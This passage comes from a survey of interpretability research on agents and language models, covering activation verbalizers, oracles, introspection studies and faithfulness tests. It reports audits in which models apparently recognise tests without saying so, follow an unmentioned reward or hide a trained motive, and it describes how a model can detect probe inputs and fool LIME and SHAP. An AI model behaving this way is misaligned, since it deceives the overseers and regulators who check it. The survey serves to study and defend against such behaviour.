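$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here *g* is the memory at square (*x*, *y*), and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the list of weights for prediction *k*. Along the short route, they added the weights for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way, so merely confusing the agent was not enough. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of a similar size. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each kind:

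| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits with random weights worked surprisingly often for walking, and their results varied widely, perhaps because some disturbances on the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing, because random edits almost never produced it. After an edit, the arrows on the rest of the board often changed to match the new route, which suggests that the agent had changed its plan.

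This is strong evidence that "it went left because it plans to push that box around the wall" can be a faithful explanation of this agent. But the approach suits Sokoban particularly well, because each square of the board has its own place in the agent's memory and the researchers could guess what a plan would consist of. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

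### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe needs someone to name the concept first, which rules out finding ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without names. When AlphaZero considers a position, its search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that is stronger along the preferred line at every step:

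$$\min\lVert \mathbf{v}\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

Here **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of **v**'s entries keeps most of them at zero, so the concept stays compact.

Many directions satisfy these conditions, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if another AI that lacked it got better at such positions after training on examples, and only if the concept contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers call this "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess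 board" and admit that labels oversimplify, so they taught the concepts through examples.

Four top grandmasters first tried puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of puzzles in which each found AlphaZero's move rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

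All four players improved, but with so few of them, practice or easier puzzles in the last round could account for some of the gain. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero's moves. They suggest that the positions picked out by a direction share something that experts can learn, a kind of understanding that heat maps had not given them. They don't show that AlphaZero chose its moves because of that direction.

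### Turning an activation into text

Chess players can learn from examples, but an overseer of a language model would rather read a sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to produce one. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and their method uses two modified copies of the model they want to explain:

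1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one point, usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.
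4. The researchers measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original.
5. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. It also rewards the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Nobody has to know what an activation really means, because the activation itself is the answer that the system tries to reproduce. The quantity that both copies learn to reduce is

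$$\mathcal{L}=\operatorname{E}_{h}\,\operatorname{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\operatorname{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation *h̄*. If that guess has an error of 1 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.3, the fraction explained is 0.7.

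Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in the text. The system explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after this stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs began producing garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

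### From rabbit to mouse

When given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a line about a starving rabbit. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had picked its rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which left a direction Δ for the change from rabbit to mouse. They then added this direction to the model's real activation at that one point:

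$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several words.

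The rhyme result also has a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word is a number, so the edit seems to have changed what the model took the situation to be. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

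### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method while checking new models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

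In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces causes inside the network gave the same result.

The researchers also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only in tests would give false reassurance. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports such signs in 16% of runs of a destructive coding test and on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model never voiced any suspicion in the destructive coding test.

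The researchers examined 50 points in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned testing. The percentages therefore don't measure how strongly the model believed it was in a test, and checking more points would raise them. The verbalizer, a copy of the same model, might also recognize a famous benchmark from its topic and add the mention of testing itself. The best evidence against this is that mentions of testing rose in all six tests the researchers tried when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.

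A harder exercise used a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer's descriptions of activations and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the network. It did not have the model's training data in any of these attempts. The result depended on choosing the right layer, since descriptions from a later layer included the model's individual habits but not the motive. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so some of what it wrote may have come from what it had learned in that training rather than from the activation. The descriptions would still be useful to an auditor, but they are weaker evidence that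 the model was thinking about its motive at that moment.

### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer makes false statements at a substantial rate, and that training did not lower this rate. They measured it using statements about the model's input text, because these are easy to check. Given a passage on Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and most false statements were still related to the text.

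The training only rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor. A false detail can help, since the title of a Korean chronicle points towards Korean history whether or not it appeared in the passage. In principle, training could even produce a code shared by the two copies. Suppose we trained such a pair on the robot that goes home at four, which has no light sensor. The verbalizer might write "the corridor lights are on" whenever the clock read four, and the reconstructor would learn to turn this into the right activation with zero error.

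The researchers found little sign that the descriptions contain a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or changing the order of the points made reconstruction only slightly worse, so reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to identify a particular statement as false. Repetition is a better sign, because statements that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more likely to be true. All these checks concern statements about the text. Nobody can check a statement such as "it suspects a trick" in the same way, so the researchers look for other evidence before relying on one.

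Describing every point in a long conversation also takes too much computation to be practical, because the verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens (pieces of text) for each activation.

### Asking an activation a question

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on questions with known answers, on classification tasks and on predicting the text around an activation. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the oracles, including on tasks very unlike their training. In one demonstration, they trained a model to play a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the goal of the game and the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

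An overseer with a specific worry can ask an oracle about it directly instead of waiting for a description to mention it. But the question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could guess from the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian unprompted had no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but false answer about making brand names memorable. The training recipe was very basic, so better oracles may do this less.

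*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with testing oracles, which it calls *text inversion*. An activation contains a lot of information about the words the model has just read, so an oracle could rebuild those words, answer from them as anyone with the transcript could, and still score as well as one that had read the model's beliefs. The secret-word game is a fairer test because the word came from training and never appeared in the conversation, although good hints could still give it away. The paper proposes better conversational training data, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and positions at once. The researchers expect the largest improvements to come from a better form of training that needs no labelled answers, which they have not yet found.

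### Training a model to explain itself

Asking the model about itself would be simpler, but its answer might be plausible without being true. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question about themselves that the researchers could check. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked it how its answer would change without the hint. Running the model again without the hint shows whether its prediction was right.

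The researchers derived the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour and trained the model on them. Training also changed some of the model's answers, so a few of the explanations no longer matched its behaviour. Suppose the original model followed a hint and answered A, but would have answered B without it. The explanation it is trained to give is that its answer would change to B if the hint were removed. If the trained model now answers B with or without the hint, that explanation is false, but a model that had merely memorized its training explanations would still give it.

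The trained model usually described its new behaviour instead. Where its current behaviour and the original model's called for different explanations, its explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about flattering the user in moral judgements and 63% in a task about refusing requests. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original model's. Without that training, its answers drifted further from the original ones, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own.

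Further results make imitation an unlikely explanation. The researchers replaced Qwen's lessons with lessons from a Llama model, although the two models' correct explanations agreed only 53% of the time. The trained Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than that of either original model, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, they taught a model to answer nonsense questions without teaching it to explain its answers, and it explained 90.5% of the answers correctly.

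Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Changes that affected one tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the model has to read the same hint for both, and a model trained without the restriction on its answers had a correlation of 0.527. The increase suggests the explanation depended more on whatever produces the answer. But each model learned only one narrow task, and they don't claim that models are aware of their own thinking.

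### Does a model look inside itself?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that models can observe their internal states. For a report to count as introspection, they require that it depend on internal information that nobody could get from the input alone. They also require that the model represent its own state, not just be in it. A report can be accurate without meeting this second condition, just as a thermostat can react to its temperature without representing its own state.

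They first re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the unprocessed input words did at least as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. The models could therefore have predicted the original labels from the text alone.

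Singh and colleagues also re-examined an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. It sometimes did, and it rarely reported a change when there was none. Singh and colleagues repeated this on open-weight models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected many of the real edits, but they often reported the strange prompts as edits too. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say the models introspect, but they don't rule it out.

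In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found even less introspective ability in eight smaller open-weight models. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models' reports did not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Yet in the two models with reported probe results, a linear probe on the same activations detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models did not use in their answers. A model trained specifically to report such alterations correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so this ability can be learned.

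There is better evidence that models can predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of their reply to a prompt, without writing any reasoning first. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Discussing a similar earlier result, Singh and colleagues say a model could do this by running its usual computation and reporting the outcome. It would then have information that outsiders lack without needing to observe its own state.

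This objection weakens Guo and colleagues' result less than it may seem to. An overseer who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer needs a correct report that stays correct when the model changes, but doesn't need the model to have an inner observer. The objection matters more when someone asks a model what it believes or whether anything has gone wrong inside it. The experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Ferrara give little reason to trust the answer of a model that hasn't been trained to answer such questions, and a probe on the same network may do much better.

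## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. In training, every key that opens the door is both red and round, and every other key is blue and square. The agent's policy learns to take red keys. Researchers then fit a surrogate model to its choices, and the surrogate learns to take round ones.

| Key | Policy (uses colour) | Surrogate (uses shape) |
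|---|---|---|
| Red and round | Takes it | Takes it |
| Blue and square | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Red and square | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Blue and round | Leaves it | Takes it |

The surrogate has 100% fidelity on the training states and 0% on keys whose colour and shape conflict. Even where it predicts the agent's action correctly, the explanation "it takes round keys because they are round" is false, so matching an agent's actions does not show that a surrogate has identified the agent's reasons.

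*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result: when features are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. If we trained the key-collecting agent again, it might learn to use shape instead of colour and score just as well. A faithful ranking would put colour first for one agent and shape first for the other, so it would not be stable. A stable ranking would be wrong about one of them unless it left colour and shape unranked, which would make it incomplete. Someone explaining one particular agent can give up stability, since the explanation ought to change when the policy does, but they still need a test that can show whether the agent uses colour or shape.

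### Removing the inputs an explanation names

The most common test removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this *comprehensiveness*, and calls the reverse test, which keeps only those inputs, *sufficiency*. Cheng and colleagues describe a version of the removal test for agents, which removes the same number of features or states for each explanation method and measures how much performance drops. Saulières describes a sufficiency test in Connect4, where an agent must win while seeing only the cells that a method marked as important.

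Passing this test shows that the policy depends on the inputs the explanation names, but not how it uses them. Blanking out the key removes both its colour and its shape, so "it looks for red keys" and "it looks for round keys" get the same result.

The result is also hard to interpret because the agent has never seen a blank key and may act oddly for that reason alone. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes one solution, called remove-and-retrain, which also removes the inputs from the training data and trains the model again. *EvalAttAI* (2023) objects that the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. This objection is decisive for the key agent. If it were retrained without colour, it would learn to use shape and do just as well, so colour would look unimportant even though the original policy used nothing else.

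### What XRL-Bench measured

Researchers rarely compare their explanation methods with one another. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, only 55 did so. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a standard set of tests for methods that score the importance of each input. It covers six games, including a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs, and uses five measures:

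- **AIM** is how often the action stays the same after the important inputs are set to zero. Lower is better.
- **AUM** is the same for the unimportant inputs. Higher is better.
- **PGI** is how much the policy's output changes when the important inputs receive a little random noise. Higher is better.
- **PGU** is the same for the unimportant inputs. Lower is better.
- **RIS** is how much the explanation changes, relative to a small change in the input. Lower is better.

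The first four results are averages over different numbers of altered inputs. These are the scores of four methods in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart:

| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

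TabularSHAP is Xiong and colleagues' own method. It trains a large collection of decision trees to imitate the policy, then computes Shapley values for the trees. Although it explains the trees rather than the policy itself, it had the best score in seven of the eight masking results (AIM and AUM in the four games without images). The masking tests run the real policy, so these scores are fair evidence that TabularSHAP found inputs the policy depends on. But in Cart Pole, noise in the inputs it rated unimportant changed the output more than noise in the inputs it rated important. TabularLIME passed the noise test but failed the masking test.

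Xiong and colleagues blame the noise test, which they say lacks a solid theoretical basis. The masking test sets an input to zero, but in Cart Pole a zero for the pole's angle means that the pole is upright, so masking gives the policy false information instead of withholding it. The scoring also favours methods that produce both positive and negative values. The researchers ranked inputs by the absolute value of their importance and by its signed value, then kept the better result. For methods such as SARFA, which produce only positive values, the two rankings are the same.

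Stability is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a program that gave every input the same importance in every state would get a perfect RIS score of zero.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts like this to choices about what to compare, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the results. AIM and PGI differ in the first two. AIM sets inputs to zero and counts changed actions, while PGI adds noise and measures the change in output. A method's rank on one measure therefore doesn't show how faithful it is in general.

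### Randomizing the network

An explanation of what a network learned should change if the learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and made new saliency maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorize answers unrelated to the pictures.

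Maps based on plain gradients changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. Maps from two other methods, including Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, although randomization scrambled the positive and negative values inside it. A person judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for explanations of the trained network.

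*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the task. Its networks had to label only one of the two objects in each image. On these images, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Failing the original test may therefore reflect the images as well as the method.

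Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. The shape-based surrogate would pass, because it would change completely if we randomized the key agent's policy and fitted a new surrogate to it, but this wouldn't make "it takes round keys" true of the original agent. The test is still useful for ruling methods out. Huber and colleagues, whose results for Atari agents we discussed earlier, knew of no previous work that had applied it to saliency maps made by altering the input, even though such maps were among the most popular.

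### Changing the claimed cause

We can test the surrogate's explanation by painting a round key blue. If the policy then leaves the key alone, colour matters and the explanation is wrong. Atrey and colleagues ran tests of this kind by editing Atari games.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) have a language model run such tests before it explains an agent to a user. Their system, FAX, drafts an explanation from the output of several explanation tools and splits the draft into claims. One claim might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the situation and running the policy again. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those it can't test.

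Passing the test shows that the named feature affects the policy's behavior in the situations tested. The label may still be wrong, as it may be with edits to a network's internal state. For example, painting a red key blue can also make it darker, and the policy may be responding to brightness rather than color. An explanation can also name a real cause but leave out a more important one.

A true explanation can also fail a faithfulness test. When two inputs are redundant, like the gauge and clock that can each send a robot home, changing only one makes no difference, so FAX would reject a correct claim about either. An agent's response may also be delayed. Removing the iron might leave the next action unchanged but send the agent somewhere else ten steps later, so it is worth running the policy for more steps after the change.

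### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An explanation that describes the policy correctly should help someone predict what the agent will do in situations they haven't seen. For example, someone told "It takes red keys" should predict that the agent will leave a blue, round key. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to predict an agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, instead of its next move. But they know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label the answers by hand.

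CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which Kim and colleagues introduced along with FAX, automates the prediction of actions. It uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three policies trained with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions about an agent, a language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each pairing a change to the situation with the action that should follow. The benchmark makes each change, runs the policy and counts the correct predictions. It therefore tests whole sentences, whereas XRL-Bench tests lists of inputs. A general account of how people play Crafter should score badly.

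| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no access to the policy | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Explanation tools, put into prose | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, revised after general reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The best score without FAX was 0.20, for a dashboard that only displayed the tools' output. Fluency was nearly perfect even when most of the predictions were wrong. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft hardly helped, but testing the claims more than doubled the score.

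The comparison somewhat favours FAX because FAX checks its claims by editing a situation and running the policy, and the benchmark scores explanations the same way. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside a separate informativeness score. They didn't test whether the explanations help people predict what the agents do.

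Their results on three older datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, show another way an explanation can pass a test without being faithful. A language model that never consulted the classifier scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, and beat every method that did. It probably guessed from general knowledge, for example that high glucose suggests diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from the reoffending data and retrained the classifier, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. To test an explanation, researchers need a policy that does something an informed guesser would not expect.

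### Planting the answer

Researchers can also train an agent to have a known goal or rely on a known cue, then check whether an explanation method finds it. Greydanus and colleagues did this with hint pixels, and the two-object images work the same way. In these tests the researchers know the right answer, which they almost never do for an ordinary network.

Passing the test shows that the method can find that kind of cue in that kind of agent. The method may still miss subtler cues, since a planted cue is usually simple and the researchers know what to look for. A method could also pass by reporting the cue whether or not it is there, so the test needs a second agent without the cue.

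Reinforcement learning complicates faithfulness tests because an agent can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their CoinRun agent only for the coin, but it learned to run to the right. A method that correctly reported this would have failed a test that used the reward function as the answer. Researchers should first check that the agent learned what they meant to teach, for instance by moving the coin.

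### A limit on feature attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most widely used methods can't reliably answer a basic question: if this input changed a little, would the output change, and in which direction? The proof covers any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the credit φ that it gives the inputs always adds up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline:

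$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\operatorname{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get by itself. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the real input.

A robot with one input shows why this causes trouble. Suppose two policies give "search" a score that depends on battery charge, and the baseline is an empty battery:

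| Charge | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A's score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy B's score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At 50%, both scores are 1 point above the baseline, so a complete method must give the battery a credit of +1 in both cases. But a little more charge would lower policy A's score for searching and raise policy B's, and the credit alone doesn't show this difference.

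The theorem generalizes this. Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls. Their *sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a rise when there is one, and their *specificity* is the chance of correctly reporting that there isn't, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 50% on both, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination. The proof assumes that the model could be any function in a rich family, including those that ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes inputs outside the small range the question is about.

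This is a worst-case result, so attributions could still work well for typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only nearby inputs sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Attributions are, however, reliable for linear models, and plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most useful alternative to attribution is to query the model directly. If the output can't change faster than the input, the paper's formula implies that five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. Testing ten inputs changed together takes about 20,000 queries.

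For agents, the theorem applies to a network's output at a single moment, such as a Q-value or the probability of an action. It does not cover belief maps or reward decomposition, because neither divides credit among inputs. Beechey and colleagues' version of Shapley values also seems to fall outside it, but only because it can assign credit to an input that the policy ignores, as with the distance on the signpost. Direct queries work well for questions about the next action. They are less practical for questions about how an input affects the total reward, because each query then takes many complete runs.

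### A biased model with an innocent explanation

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show how a company could hide a biased model from a regulator who uses these two methods. LIME explains a decision by making altered copies of the input, running the model on them and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP also runs the model on altered copies, and many of the copies don't look like real cases. The company can therefore train a detector to recognize them and build a model *e* with two parts:

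$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. People are judged by *f*, but the explanation mostly describes ψ.

In one experiment, *f* predicted whether defendants would reoffend from their race alone, and ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature as most important for every defendant tested. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still did not rank race first in 84% of cases. However, the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as *f* for only 91% of defendants, and for as few as 75% of cases in another dataset.

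The attack fails if the detector can't tell altered inputs from real ones, so one response is to make the altered inputs realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence aimed at this attack. A regulator could also count the model's decisions by race, which would expose a model that labels every Black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, whatever LIME reports. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way.

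Both the attack and the replies also apply to agents. Many edited game states could never occur in play, so a policy could easily detect them and behave well whenever it does. Testers can make detection harder by using only states that the agent could reach, and they can compare its behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. They may need to do this even when nobody intends to deceive them, because language models sometimes show signs of recognizing tests, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

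### When explanations earn rewards

Developers can train a model to explain itself by rewarding explanations that people approve of. People can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but usually not whether it matches how the network reached its decision. If a robot goes home because of the time but says "my battery was low", a rater is likely to approve, and training will make that answer more common. The true explanation, "it was four o'clock", sounds like a malfunction. Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human evaluation can shift attention towards persuasiveness, and using approval as a reward goes further by training the model to persuade.

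Rewarding a model for measured faithfulness is better, but the model may learn to score well without becoming faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) edits a factor in a prompt, such as the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the model's decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the factor in its explanation when the factor influenced the decision, and for leaving it out when it didn't. This penalizes the robot's false explanation about its battery if the researchers think to edit the battery reading.

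The reward still leaves some loopholes. A model could earn it by learning to ignore the factors researchers edit, never mentioning them, and inventing reasons about everything else. If the check looks only for a mention, "I set your opinion aside" could count as admitting that the opinion was decisive. The paper doesn't report either problem, but similar ones have occurred elsewhere. The faithfulness bonus in *Why2Speak* rewarded decisions that depended on the presence of reasoning rather than its content, and language autoencoders earned rewards for accurate reconstruction while still making false statements.

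Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training, preferably tests of a different kind. If a model trained on edited prompts also does better when researchers plant a cue that was not in its training, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass the edited-prompt test.

### Readable models or good-enough explanations?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. In Slack and colleagues' summary of her argument, an explanation made afterwards isn't necessarily faithful, and it presents correlations instead of the original computation. They also cite Zachary Lipton's view that such explanations can never definitively prove or disprove that a model is unfair. The example of the keys supports Rudin, because if the policy were the written rule "take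 red keys", an inspector would see at once that it relied on colour and could ask what would happen if somebody painted the keys.

One argument for approximate explanations is that a readable policy isn't always available. The decision trees and equations that earlier researchers extracted from agents often performed worse on harder tasks, and a worse policy can also hurt people. Readability doesn't guarantee fairness either. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because a permitted input, such as postcode, can stand in for a forbidden one, such as race.

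An approximate explanation may also be good enough for a particular job. Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP on computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. The fighters kept repeating a basic attack when they should have followed it with a special one. The explanation indicated that the special attack was unavailable at that moment. Engineers then found a programming error that made the game treat the fighters as though they had left the ground. Once they fixed it, the fighters learned the combination. The explanation described a surrogate, but this did little harm because the engineers could check the suspected fault in the code.

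If an explanation reveals no fault, it gives a regulator deciding whether to approve the model nothing further to check, and the company may have a reason to hide something. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method that addresses it directly, which seems the best way to settle most of the dispute. An approximate explanation can suggest where to look for a fault, since a wrong suggestion mainly wastes time, but the regulator shouldn't rely on it to show that no fault exists. A readable policy is better for that purpose if one performs nearly as well. If none does, the regulator should test the policy's behaviour directly, including in situations where the acceptable reason and the unacceptable one lead to different actions.
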